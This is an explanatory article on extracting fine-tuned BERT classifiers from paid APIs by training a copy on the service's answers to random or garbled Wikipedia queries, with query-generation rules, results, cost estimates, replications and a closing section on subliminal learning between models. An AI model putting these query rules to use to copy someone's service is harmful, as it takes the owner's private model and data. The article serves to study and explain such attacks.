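# Extracting fine-tuned BERT classifiers through an API with the public pretrained model and random queries

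## What is a fine-tuned BERT classifier, and what does it mean to extract one?

In a model extraction attack, someone who can only send inputs to a machine-learning model and read its outputs builds a working copy of it. Companies commonly sell this kind of access through an API (application programming interface, a channel by which one program calls another). Customers pay per query to submit text, and the model stays on the company's servers. Many text services are built on BERT, a public pretrained network. The company adds a small part of its own to BERT, then trains the combined model on private data. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) showed that an outsider who downloads the same public network can copy such a service by training on its answers, even when the queries are random strings of words.

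### BERT, the backbone and the head

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google released in October 2018. It is a transformer, a neural network of stacked layers in which every position in a text draws information from every other position. The input is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and a special marker is added at the start. For each token, the network outputs a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Each vector depends on the whole input, so "bank" has a different vector in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

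In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a network mainly to fill in hidden words. They picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and adjusted the network's weights to predict the original tokens at those positions. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence followed another in the source. Neither task needs human labels, so they could train it on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They then put the weights online. BERT-base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters, and BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters.

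Nobody buys a service that fills in hidden words. To make a sentiment classifier, a developer treats BERT as a *backbone*, the large network that turns text into vectors, and puts a *head* on top, usually a single linear layer that turns a vector into an answer. For classification the head reads only the vector v that belongs to the marker at the front of the text, and computes

p = softmax(Wv),

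where W is a table of weights with one row per class, and softmax is the function that converts the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. The complete classifier is g = head ∘ backbone: the backbone runs first, and the head runs on its output. With two classes and BERT-large, W holds 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 weights, about one for every 166,000 in the backbone.

*Fine-tuning* is the training that follows. The head starts from random weights and the backbone from the public ones, and the developer trains both together on labelled examples of the task, at a small learning rate so that each step changes the weights only slightly. This takes little compute: starting from the public weights, anyone can reproduce each result in Devlin and colleagues in at most an hour on one of Google's Cloud TPU accelerators. A developer can also keep the public weights fixed, which is called a *frozen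 backbone*, and train only the layers on top. On a task of spotting names in text, the best frozen version that Devlin and colleagues tried, which had a small recurrent network on top, scored within 0.3 points of full fine-tuning.

| Part of the service | Size | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and vocabulary | 12 or 24 layers, 30,000 tokens | Everyone |
| Pretrained backbone weights | 110 million (base) or 340 million (large) | Everyone |
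| Backbone weights after fine-tuning | The same number | The owner only |
| Two-class head | 1,536 weights (base) or 2,048 (large) | The owner only |
| Labelled training data | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples | The owner only |

Strictly speaking, all 340 million weights of a fine-tuned BERT-large are private, since fine-tuning can change every one of them. The attacker has the pretrained weights from which fine-tuning started. If the backbone was frozen during fine-tuning, only the head is private, and an attacker can in principle recover it by solving equations.

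### Extraction and what the API gives away

The model behind the API is the *victim model*, and the attacker's copy is the *extracted model*. The attacker composes inputs, sends each input x to the victim, records the answer g(x), and trains their own model on the pairs. In the attack on BERT, this training is ordinary fine-tuning. The attacker downloads the public backbone, adds a randomly initialized head, and uses the victim's answers in place of human labels. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) classes this as substitute model training, and separates it from equation-solving attacks, which compute the victim's parameters directly.

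How much an attacker learns from each answer depends on its form. Given a sentence, a sentiment service might return a *soft label*, the full list of class probabilities, such as "negative 77%, positive 23%". Or it might return a *hard label*, just "negative". *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes more levels of output, from the label alone, through the top few scores, to the raw numbers that go into the softmax. A soft label shows how close the victim was to giving a different answer, and for some victims this information improves the copy considerably. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that used 10,000 queries on a classifier of small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset). The copy agreed with the victim on 64% of test images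 when trained on hard labels and on 77% when trained on soft ones.

Engineers have long trained one model on another's outputs for legitimate reasons, usually to compress a large model into one small enough for a phone. This is called *distillation*, and extraction uses much the same training step. But as Krishna and Papernot point out in *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?*, someone distilling a model normally has its original training data, or similar data, and can read all of its confidence scores and sometimes its internal vectors. An extractor has no such data and sees only what the API returns, though some APIs return full probabilities, so the difference in access isn't always clear. The extractor also doesn't need the copy to be smaller than the original. The missing data is the harder obstacle, because the attacker has to invent the inputs.

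### Two ways to score a copy

*Accuracy* is the share of real test inputs on which a model gives the correct answer. *Agreement* is the share on which the extracted model and the victim give the same answer, right or wrong:

agreement = (number of test inputs x for which g′(x) = g(x)) ÷ (number of test inputs),

where g is the victim and g′ the copy. The correct answer appears nowhere in this formula. Five invented film-review sentences show how the two measures come apart.

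| Sentence | Correct | Victim | Copy | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny film. | positive | positive | positive | yes |
| Two hours I will never get back. | negative | negative | negative | yes |
| The acting is superb. | positive | positive | positive | yes |
| Hardly the disaster everyone predicted. | positive | **negative** | positive | no |
| This could have been a great film. | negative | negative | **positive** | no |

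The victim and the copy each get four of the five sentences right, so both have an accuracy of 80%. They agree on only three, or 60%, because they fail on different sentences. If the victim has accuracy a and the copy accuracy b, their agreement can range from a + b − 1 (when their mistakes never coincide) to 1 − |a − b|. Two models that are each right 80% of the time can therefore agree on between 60% and 100% of inputs. If they made their mistakes independently on a two-class task, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. High agreement between two accurate models is weak evidence of copying by itself, since any two good classifiers agree on most easy inputs.

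Which score matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants to stop paying for the service, or to sell a rival one, needs an accurate copy and doesn't need it to repeat the victim's mistakes. Someone preparing a further attack needs agreement. For example, an attacker might study a copy of a spam filter to find a message the filter will miss, which requires the copy to make the same mistakes as the filter. Jagielski and colleagues call agreement "fidelity" and observe that the two aims conflict whenever the victim is imperfect, because a faithful copy has to reproduce errors that an accurate one would avoid.

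They also found a practical limit on how closely a copy can match its victim. They repeatedly trained copies on the same victim-labelled set of small clothing pictures, varying only the random choices in training. Even with the victim's starting weights and data order, agreement on test images peaked at 93.7%, on a task where accuracy was about 90%. The remaining disagreement came from tiny differences in the order of hardware arithmetic. A copy made by training is therefore unlikely to reach 100% agreement, however good the queries.

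### The four tasks

Krishna and colleagues tested their attack on four standard collections of labelled English text, each standing in for a company's private data.

SST-2 is a sentiment classification task. The input is one sentence from a film review, such as "a dull, overlong mess", and the output is positive or negative (here, negative). The training set has 67,349 examples.

In MNLI, the task is to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. If the premise is "The museum closes at five on Sundays", the hypothesis "The museum is open on Sundays" follows from it and is labelled entailment. "The museum never opens at weekends" is a contradiction, and "The museum charges for entry" is neutral. MNLI is the largest of the four datasets, with 392,702 training pairs, and random guessing among its three classes would be right about a third of the time.

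In SQuAD (version 1.1, with 87,599 training examples), the model reads a paragraph and a question and marks the stretch of the paragraph that answers the question. The head has two vectors, one to score each token as a possible start of the answer and one to score it as a possible end. Since an answer can be partly right, the usual score is F1, which measures the overlap in words. Suppose the question is when a bridge opened, and the reference answer is "May 1932". A model that marks "in May 1932" has two correct words out of three (precision 2/3) and misses none (recall 1). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × (2/3 × 1) ÷ (2/3 + 1) = 0.8, usually written as 80. Exact match, a stricter score, gives this answer zero. Researchers can compute either score against the reference answers to measure accuracy, or against the victim's answers to measure agreement.

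BoolQ also pairs a paragraph with a question, but the answer is yes or no. For example, if the paragraph says that a lighthouse has run without a keeper since 1988, and the question is whether a keeper still works there, the answer is no. BoolQ is the smallest set, with 9,427 training examples, and its answers are unbalanced, so a model that always gave the more common answer would score 62.1%.

### What attackers were thought to need

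Research on probing classifiers through queries began with spam. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) considered linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature of a message and block it if the total passes a threshold. The spammer sees only hard labels, meaning whether each message is blocked or delivered. Starting from one message of each kind, the spammer changes one feature at a time until the label changes, then searches along every other feature for the point at which it changes again. For features that vary continuously, Lowd and Meek proved that this closely approximates every weight in a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The spammer's goal was to find the smallest change that would get a message delivered, so a complete copy of the filter was unnecessary.

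Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues made copying the goal in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They extracted models that they had trained in their own accounts on the commercial platforms of Amazon and BigML. In their local experiments, random inputs were enough to copy simple models that returned probabilities. After 11,125 random queries to a network with one hidden layer and 2,225 parameters, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. When models returned only hard labels, the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

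Random queries worked less well on deeper networks. Pal and colleagues sent 100,000 images of uniform noise to their CIFAR-10 classifier, which sorts pictures into ten classes, and the resulting copy agreed with it on 10.6% of real test images, about what guessing would achieve. The copy failed because the victim labelled most of the noise "frog", so its answers carried almost no information about the other nine classes. Random words did little better on three of four text tasks. On IMDB film reviews, which have two classes, agreement was 53% with random words and 86% with about 89,000 Wikipedia sentences, even though the sentences had nothing to do with films. On the fourth task, classifying single sentences from film reviews, the gap between random words and Wikipedia was much smaller.

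By 2019 most researchers therefore expected an attacker to need coherent data, preferably related to the task. Jagielski and colleagues assumed the attacker had natural, unlabelled inputs and left attacks without such inputs to future work. Pal and colleagues, however, had extracted models without task-related text, and Krishna and colleagues cite work that extracted a four-layer handwriting classifier using only noise. But handwritten characters are an easy case, and nobody had shown anything similar for a large language model.

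The text classifiers in Pal and colleagues' experiments were also small convolutional networks. They started with pretrained vectors for single words and had to learn from the training examples how words combine. A copy of such a network has to learn this from the attacker's queries, which is hard when the queries are random words. An attacker who starts from BERT already has a network that handles whole sentences. Krishna and colleagues suspected that BERT's rich vectors and its need for only a thin head, which made it convenient for developers, would also make the finished services easier to copy.

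## How does the attack work, and how good are the copies?

Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on each of the four datasets to make a victim model, then attacked it as an outsider who could only send text and read the answers. The attacker knew what task the victim performed and whether it took one text or two, and started from the same public BERT-large. The attacker had none of the training data and never sent a real example of the task.

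The attacker generates queries with a short program, labels them with the victim model's answers, and fine-tunes the public pretrained model on the resulting pairs. In the main experiments, the attacker sends as many queries as there are examples in the victim's training set, a query budget of 1x. The copy therefore learns from invented texts labeled by a machine, whereas the victim learned from the same number of real texts labeled by people. Collecting answers and fine-tuning are routine, so most of the design work went into the queries.

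### Two ways of making queries

Both generators draw on WikiText-103, a public collection of Wikipedia articles. To make a RANDOM query for the sentiment task, the program keeps the 10,000 most frequent words in the collection and picks a length from the lengths of real Wikipedia sentences. It then draws that many words uniformly, so "the" and "destroyers" are equally likely to appear. The victim scored one such query, "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection", as 76.54% negative.

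A WIKI query for the same task starts as a real sentence. The program then replaces every word outside the top 10,000 with a random word from that list, which leaves many of the sentences slightly garbled. The victim rated one such sentence, "So many were produced that thousands were Brown's by coin 1973", 98.59% positive.

Tasks with two inputs need an extra rule, because the two texts in a real pair usually share words, while two independent random strings would share almost none. For MNLI, the program makes a premise the same way it makes a sentiment query. To make the hypothesis, it copies the premise, then three times picks a word at random and replaces it with another random word.

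Queries for SQuAD and BoolQ need a whole passage as well as a question. The WIKI generator uses a real Wikipedia paragraph as the passage. The RANDOM generator keeps only a paragraph's length and fills it with words drawn in proportion to their frequency in Wikipedia, so its passages are full of "of" and "the". Both generators make questions from words drawn at random from the passage, so the questions are nonsense even when the passage is real. A SQuAD question has between 5 and 15 of these words, with one of 22 opening words such as "What", "Where" or "According" in front and a question mark at the end. A BoolQ question opens with a word such as "is" or "does" and has no question mark, like the real questions in that dataset.

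Krishna and colleagues chose these rules by trying several variants and comparing the resulting copies on real development data (labelled examples kept out of training). An attacker without labelled examples could not have made that comparison, but anyone can now reuse the published rules.

### Two queries, from words to label

One RANDOM premise for MNLI was "Mike zone fights Woods Second State known, defined come". The program replaced three words to make the hypothesis "Mike zone released, Woods Second HMS males defined come". Neither string means anything, so no reader could say whether the second contradicts the first. The victim assigned a probability of 99.89% to contradiction and split the remaining 0.11% between entailment and neutral. The attacker stores both strings and the three probabilities as one training example.

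The standard way to train on soft labels is to minimize the cross-entropy between the victim's probabilities p and the copy's probabilities q:

L = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ,

where k runs over the three classes. If the untrained copy gives each class a probability of about one third, the loss on this example is log 3, or about 1.10. If training brings q all the way to p, the loss falls to about 0.01. Fine-tuning reduces the average of this loss over all the pairs.

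For SQuAD, one RANDOM passage begins with "a of Wood, curate him and the" and continues with similar nonsense. The program drew ten words and produced the question "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?" The victim marked "Alumni terrestrial the of of roads Kashyap" as the answer. These are the ninth to fifteenth words of the passage, directly after "Stop", which is also in the question. The training example consists of the passage, the question, and the answer's start and end positions, 9 and 15. The copy's head learns to give those two positions the highest scores.

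With a WIKI passage, the result can look almost sensible. One real paragraph describes the evacuation of Allied troops in the winter of 1915 and mentions the "proximity of Ottoman forces". The program generated the question "For The proximity to the from untenable more?", and the victim answered "Ottoman forces".

### Results with as many queries as training examples

The table gives each model's score on the real development set of its task. SQuAD scores are F1, and the others are the percentage of inputs classified correctly. The last row shows the results of repeating the BoolQ attack with 50 times as many queries.

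| Task | Queries | Victim | RANDOM copy | WIKI copy | Agreement with victim (RANDOM / WIKI) | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 92.8 / 94.9 | $62 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 80.4 / 82.2 | $388 |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 78.1 / 86.6 | $115 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 76.1 | did not converge | 66.8 | – / 72.5 | $5 |
| BoolQ, 50x | 471,350 | 76.1 | not reported | 72.7 | – / 84.7 | $516 |

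The attack works best on sentiment classification. A copy fine-tuned only on random words classified 90.1% of real film reviews correctly, three percentage points below the victim model, which was trained on 67,349 labelled reviews. In earlier work on a similar task, classifying IMDB film reviews with small convolutional networks, random words produced a copy that was barely better than guessing.

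MNLI copies lose more accuracy, 8.0 points with WIKI queries and 9.5 with RANDOM. The victim is wrong on 14.2% of pairs and the RANDOM copy on 23.7%, so the copy makes two thirds more errors. In their abstract, Krishna and colleagues describe an extracted model as "only slightly worse than the victim model", which is fair for SST-2 but understates the loss on MNLI.

The choice of query generator matters more on SQuAD than on the other tasks. A copy trained with real paragraphs (WIKI) keeps 95% of the victim's F1 score, while one trained with random paragraphs (RANDOM) keeps 87%. The gap is wider on exact match, where the victim scores 83.9, the WIKI copy 77.1 and the RANDOM copy 68.5.

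The attack largely failed on BoolQ. With RANDOM queries, training did not converge. Krishna and colleagues suggest, without testing either explanation, that a yes or no may carry too little information about such a complex task, or that the victim may be too inaccurate to learn from. The WIKI copy reached 66.8%, but always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. The victim is 14.0 points above that baseline and the copy only 4.7, so the copy recovered about a third of the victim's gain over the baseline. With 50 times the queries, it recovered about three quarters.

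These results are all for models from 2019. Each is a single figure without error bars, so a difference of about a point, such as the one between RANDOM and WIKI on SST-2, may be partly due to chance.

### When the service returns only the winning answer

For the three classification tasks, the main experiments assumed that the service returned soft labels. When Krishna and colleagues repeated the WIKI attacks with hard labels only, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3% on SST-2, from 77.8% to 77.1% on MNLI, and from 66.8% to 66.0% on BoolQ. SQuAD needed no such test because the attacker already saw only the chosen answer in the main experiments.

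Hard labels harm the copy far less here than in the earlier attack on the CIFAR-10 picture classifier, probably in part because the BERT victim is so confident. In the WIKI examples for MNLI that Krishna and colleagues print, the victim assigns its chosen class a probability between 98.4% and 99.9%. Rounding such a soft label up to 100% removes little information. The victim was less confident about some of the random strings in the sentiment task, but the hard-label test did not include RANDOM queries.

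### What the queries would have cost

Krishna and colleagues trained the victim models themselves, so they didn't pay for queries. The costs in the table are their estimates of what the same number of queries would have cost at Google's prices. Google sold sentiment analysis, so the $62 for SST-2 is the price of a comparable service. It sold nothing like MNLI, SQuAD or BoolQ, so they extrapolated the estimates for those tasks from its prices for sentiment analysis and entity analysis (finding the people, places and organizations in a text). They justify this on the grounds that every victim is BERT-large plus one layer and so needs a similar amount of computing for texts of similar length.

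The published cost estimates are easy to check by hand. Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language pricing* lists the same rates in 2026: the first 5,000 units each month are free, and the next 995,000 cost $1.00 per thousand. A unit is a text of up to 1,000 characters, and longer texts count as several units. SST-2 sentences are short, so its 67,349 queries are one unit each and cost (67,349 − 5,000) ÷ 1,000 × $1.00 = $62.35, which matches the published estimate. The same calculation for SQuAD's 87,599 queries gives $82.60, but the published estimate is $115.01 because many passages are longer than 1,000 characters, which brings the total to about 120,000 units. These lengths come from the original datasets, and an attacker's own queries could be longer or shorter.

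The real cost could be higher if another provider charged more, or lower if an attacker spread the queries over several accounts with free allowances or sent them through a public web page that uses the model. For comparison, Google did sell translation, and a million queries of 100 characters each would have cost $2,000. The estimates leave out the computing needed to train the copy. They are good evidence that a few hundred dollars would buy enough answers, but weaker evidence of what any particular service would charge.

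### Did anyone else get the same result?

Two industrial groups repeated the attack within about a year. In *Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks* (2020), Nizar and Kobren of Oracle extracted a SQuAD model at 1x, using the smaller BERT-base for both victim and copy. On 1,000 development questions, the victim scored 89.9 F1, the WIKI copy 83.6 and the RANDOM copy 75.8. The copies lost 6.3 and 14.1 points, compared with 4.5 and 11.5 in the original experiment. When Krishna and colleagues had used BERT-base for both models, their WIKI copy scored a similar 83.0.

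Nizar and Kobren also tried the attack on SQuAD 2.0, a later version in which a third of the questions have no answer in the paragraph. The WIKI copy reached only 57.9 F1. The victim returned "no answer" for most of the random questions, which gave the copy no answer span to learn from in those cases.

In *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots* (2020), Keskar, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce attacked an MNLI model with about 392,000 random pairs and kept only the hard labels. The victim and the copy both used RoBERTa-large, a variant of BERT with the same basic design. The victim scored 90.6% and the copy 84.3%. The original hard-label test had not tried random words. This copy lost 6.3 points, while the original RANDOM copy lost 9.5 with full probabilities. Because the base model also changed, the comparison can't rule out that hard labels make the copy less accurate, but they clearly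 don't prevent the attack.

The random words still have to come from a suitable vocabulary, which in these experiments is general English. When Keskar and colleagues replaced the WikiText-103 vocabulary with one from research papers on COVID-19, a copy built on a multilingual base model fell from 78.6% to chance.

Three years later, *MeaeQ* (Dai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) reported less favourable results with BERT-base, hard labels and only a few hundred queries. It mentions in a footnote, without figures, that random-word queries did not work well, and it uses real Wikipedia sentences as its baseline. With 201 of these sentences, copies of an SST-2 victim agreed with it on 67.8% of test inputs on average, and the results varied widely over ten runs.

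The baseline failed on a hate-speech detector. Copies trained on 191 sentences agreed with the victim on 45.2% of test inputs in every run, as one would expect if they always gave the same answer. The cause seems to be that Wikipedia contains little hate speech. Dai and colleagues found that the victim's answers to random Wikipedia sentences could be as lopsided as 30 to 1, and at that ratio 191 queries contain about six examples of the rarer class. The 201 queries for SST-2 are 0.3% of the victim's training set, so these results don't contradict the ones at 1x, but they do show that an attacker can't rely on the method when queries are scarce or when one of the classes rarely occurs in general text.

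Research on compressing models also offers indirect support. In an experiment in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Data-Free Distillation for Text Classification* (2020), a six-layer BERT learned from a twelve-layer one using strings of random words. The small model scored 85.4% on news topics (compared with 94.2% for the large model), 93.9% on a task with 14 encyclopedia categories (compared with 99.4%) and 77.1% on IMDB film reviews (compared with 88.5%). This extends the finding to other kinds of classification, but the small model started from some of the large one's fine-tuned layers, which no outsider would have.

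### The same task, but a different function

The experiments so far measure how well a copy performs the victim's task, not whether it computes the same function. The copies of BERT are poor by the stricter standard of *functional equivalence*, which Jagielski and colleagues define as g′(x) = g(x) for every possible input x, including inputs that no customer would ever send.

The copies resemble their victims on real inputs. On SST-2, the victim misclassifies 6.9% of reviews, the WIKI copy misclassifies 8.6%, and the two disagree on 5.1%. Because there are only two classes, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If both are wrong on s% of reviews, then (6.9 − s) + (8.6 − s) = 5.1, so s = 5.2. The copy therefore repeats about three quarters of the victim's mistakes. But almost any model would misclassify some reviews, so a second BERT trained on real reviews might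 well repeat many of the same mistakes without copying the victim.

To get a baseline for agreement on SQuAD, Krishna and colleagues trained five victims on the same real data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, and measured how much their answers overlapped. The table compares that figure with the agreement between each copy and its victim, all in F1.

| Questions | WIKI copy and its victim | RANDOM copy and its victim | Two separately trained victims |
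|---|---|---|---|
| Real development questions | 86.6 | 78.1 | 90.4 |
| New WIKI queries | 59.2 | – | 53.0 |
| New RANDOM queries | – | 50.5 | 41.2 |

On real questions, each copy agrees with its victim less than a second victim trained on the same data would. On new nonsense queries from the generator that produced the copies' training data, each copy's agreement with its victim drops steeply, to 59.2 and 50.5. Two such victims agree even less on these queries, because fine-tuning on real questions leaves a model's answers to nonsense largely to chance. Since the copies match their victim on nonsense better than a second victim does, they do learn some of its arbitrary behaviour, but they miss much of it.

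The copy did learn the answers it was given. When Krishna and colleagues tested a WIKI copy on about 90 of the queries in its own training data, its answers overlapped with the victim's by 96.7 F1. The overlap was 59.2 on new queries of the same kind and 86.6 on real questions, which it had never seen. The copy had memorized many answers to nonsense queries without learning to predict the answers to new ones, but it had learned to answer real questions.

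Picture classifiers show a similar split. Jagielski and colleagues' copies of a clothing-picture classifier agreed with it on about 93% of test pictures but only about 60% of uniform-noise images. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that exact copying can be impractical for any attacker who sees only inputs and outputs. A network with two layers and a width of 3k can return zero everywhere except on a fraction p⁻ᵏ of its possible inputs, where p is the number of values that each input feature can take. An attacker must find that small region to copy the network exactly, which takes on the order of pᵏ queries in the worst case. For p = 256 and k = 10, that is about 10²⁴ queries. Such networks are mathematical constructions rather than commercial text classifiers, but they show that no general method can guarantee an exact copy with a practical number of queries.

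Later papers sometimes blur the distinction. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which proposes a defence for large language models, cites the 2019 work as showing that BERT-based services "can be extracted with high fidelity". That fits the 94.9% agreement on film reviews reasonably well, but not the 59.2 F1 on new WIKI queries. Predictions of the victim's responses to strange input based on the SQuAD copy would often be wrong.

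## Why do meaningless queries carry useful information?

In the attack on BERT, the model's answers to nonsense reveal how it treats real text, which isn't guaranteed in general. They do so partly because of the rules that turn random words into queries. Krishna and colleagues tried many versions of these rules for MNLI and SQuAD and trained a separate copy on the queries from each. Some versions produced far more useful queries than others.

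### Nonsense with the right structure

The table shows the copy's accuracy on real MNLI pairs for different ways of making the hypothesis. The victim's accuracy was 85.8%.

| How the program makes the hypothesis | Premise of random words from MNLI's vocabulary | Premise is a Wikipedia sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a second, unrelated text | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Shuffles the words of the premise | 66.6 | 56.1 |
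| Replaces one word | 76.7 | 72.8 |
| Replaces two words | 77.0 | 74.6 |
| Replaces three words | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Replaces four words | 77.7 | 76.5 |

Two strings of random words that differ in only a few places make a better query than two unrelated Wikipedia sentences, even though the sentences are grammatical. Most of the useful information therefore comes from the relation between the two texts, and grammar adds little. Random words even do better than real sentences in every row, although this comparison favours them because they come from MNLI's own vocabulary, which an outsider wouldn't have.

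The victim's predictions explain the pattern. It almost always predicts "neutral" or "contradiction" when the two texts share few words, and mostly predicts "entailment" when the hypothesis is the premise with its words shuffled. When three or four words are replaced, its predictions spread over all three classes. Krishna and colleagues show three Wikipedia pairs made by replacing three words, and the victim put one in each class, each with more than 98% confidence. They note a parallel with a 2019 finding by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen that models trained on MNLI rely heavily on word overlap.

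A lopsided set of answers teaches little, and entropy puts a number on this. If class k receives a share pₖ of the answers, a hard label carries on average at most

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

bits of information. Three equally common classes give 1.58 bits per answer. If 90% of the answers fell in one class and 5% in each of the others, the figure would be 0.57 bits. The same problem ruined the noise attack on the picture classifier that called nearly everything a frog.

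Common words also help. When the program replaced the rarer words in Wikipedia premises with random common ones, the copy's accuracy rose from 76.0% to 77.8%, even though the sentences made less sense. A plausible reason is that common words appeared more often in BERT's pretraining text, so its vectors for them are better. But these are single runs, and a difference of this size could be partly luck.

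On SQuAD, the rules for the passage and the question both matter. This table gives the copy's F1 on real questions when the program adds an opening word and a question mark to the words it draws from the passage, and when it doesn't.

| Passage | Passage words only | With question word and question mark |
|---|---|---|
| Real Wikipedia paragraph | 81.7 | 86.1 |
| Random words, drawn by frequency | 71.0 | 79.1 |
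| Random words, drawn by frequency, SQuAD passage lengths | 70.7 | 80.7 |
| Random words, drawn uniformly, SQuAD passage lengths | 52.8 | 72.6 |

When passages have the same lengths as SQuAD's, drawing words by frequency instead of uniformly adds 8 points if the question has an opening word and 18 if it doesn't. Uniform draws from the full vocabulary give mostly rare words and few of the small words, such as "of" and "the", that mark where English phrases begin and end.

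The question word and question mark raise the score by 8 points with the standard RANDOM queries and by 4 with the WIKI ones. In real questions, the opening word indicates what kind of answer to look for, such as a date after "When". The program picks its opening words at random, so the attacker probably sees how the victim responds to each one.

A copy can learn from a meaningless question, as one WIKI query shows. The passage says that the actor Seth Rogen and a partner co-wrote *Superbad* and several other films. The question begins "What's a Hears co-wrote Sausage Aliens", and the victim answered "Superbad", the first title after "co-wrote" in the passage. The answer is still an example of a sensible strategy of finding a word that the question shares with the passage and then picking a nearby phrase of a suitable kind.

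The sentiment task has only one input, so its queries need no such rule. Single words alone may reveal much of what a sentiment classifier has learned, which would help explain why random words worked almost as well as real sentences on this task.

### Answers that survive a change of seed

Besides being balanced, the victim's answers have to depend on the query in a way that another network can learn. If the victim picked each answer uniformly at random, its answers would be balanced, but a copy would learn nothing from them.

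Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD victims with different random seeds. The victims gave nearly the same answers to the questions they were trained on (96.9 F1), but often differed on nonsense queries, more so on RANDOM than on WIKI ones. When the victims differ on a query, a copy trained on one victim's answer learns something about that victim but little about the task.

If so, queries on which the victims agree should make better training data. Krishna and colleagues tested this by generating ten times as many queries as SQuAD has training examples and sorting them by how well the five victims agreed. They then trained copies on the queries with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, and random selections of the same size. The high-agreement queries produced clearly better copies than the other two, and the advantage was largest for small training sets.

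An attacker can't sort queries this way, because doing so requires several victim models trained on the private data. Krishna and colleagues suggest measuring agreement among several extracted models instead, but leave that for later work. The result also doesn't explain why some nonsense queries produce stable answers. High-agreement queries might be more similar to real questions, at least in how BERT processes them.

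### Can people read the queries?

To test whether the query rules had produced questions that make some sense, Krishna and colleagues recruited English-speaking graduate students who knew nothing about the research. Three students answered each set of twenty questions. One set contained real SQuAD questions, and two others contained WIKI and RANDOM queries on which all five victims had given the same answer.

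On the real questions, the students exactly matched the reference answer 77% of the time. On the nonsense queries, they matched the victims' unanimous answer 23% of the time for WIKI and 22% for RANDOM, with F1 scores of 33 and 32. The average overlap between two students' answers was 93 F1 on real questions, but only 45 on WIKI queries and 30 on RANDOM ones.

In interviews, the students said they had looked for words shared by the question and the passage, then picked a name or other entity as the answer. People can therefore see part of the signal, the word overlap that the query rules create. But this strategy usually failed to find the answer that five separately trained networks had all chosen. The percentages are rough because each set had only 60 answers, though the gap between 77% and 22% is far too large to be due to chance.

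### Good features or a shared start

The five victims shared the SQuAD training data and the public BERT weights, neither of which the students had. The attacker also has the BERT weights, and there are two accounts of how they might help.

One explanation is that BERT supplies good features. Its vectors already record what each word is, how it relates to its neighbours and whether it appears elsewhere in the input. They do this even for odd text, though less reliably. Fine-tuning then adds a fairly simple rule that maps these features to answers. An attacker can learn the rule from nonsense queries that trigger the same features, then apply it to real text because the attacker's pretrained model computed similar features from the start. Krishna and colleagues lean towards this view.

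The other explanation depends on the victim and the copy both starting from the public BERT weights. Fine-tuning changed those weights to produce the victim. Training the copy to imitate the victim may change its weights in the same direction, almost regardless of the queries. The answers would then work more as clues to how the victim's weights changed than as examples of a rule.

| | Good features | Shared start |
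|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses an equally good but separately pretrained backbone | Little loss | Large loss |
| Attacker changes the query rules | Large effect, since the queries must bring out the rule | Almost any query helps somewhat |
| Victim has quirks that the queries don't touch | The copy doesn't acquire them | The copy may acquire them |

Both explanations could apply at once. The idea that the shared starting point matters comes from research on *subliminal learning* done after the BERT attack appeared in 2019. In subliminal learning, a student network picks up a teacher's abilities or preferences from data that seem unrelated to them.

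### The theorem and the noise images

Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025, in work that *Nature* published in 2026. They supported it with a theorem, which *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) restates. If the teacher and student start from identical weights, and the student takes one gradient descent step towards the teacher's output on any input, the student's weights move partly in the direction that training moved the teacher's, unless the two directions are exactly at right angles.

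A short calculation shows why, if training minimizes squared error. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and Δ the small change that training made to the teacher. For some input x, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's and student's outputs at x then differ by about JΔ. A gradient step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

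s = εJᵀJΔ,

where ε is a small positive number. To see whether s points the same way as Δ, take their inner product:

s · Δ = ε‖JΔ‖².

A squared length can't be negative, whatever x is. It is zero only if, to this order of approximation, the teacher's change did not affect its output at x.

The guarantee requires identical starting weights and does not specify how large the useful part of the step is. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) interprets it as applying only to the student's first update, with no promise that later updates will keep pointing the same way.

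Cloud and colleagues also gave a demonstration with handwritten digits, which Kitkana and Arora reran with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). Their network has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on real digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same weights as the untrained teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. It still classified 55% of real test digits correctly on average, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%, where guessing would get about 10%.

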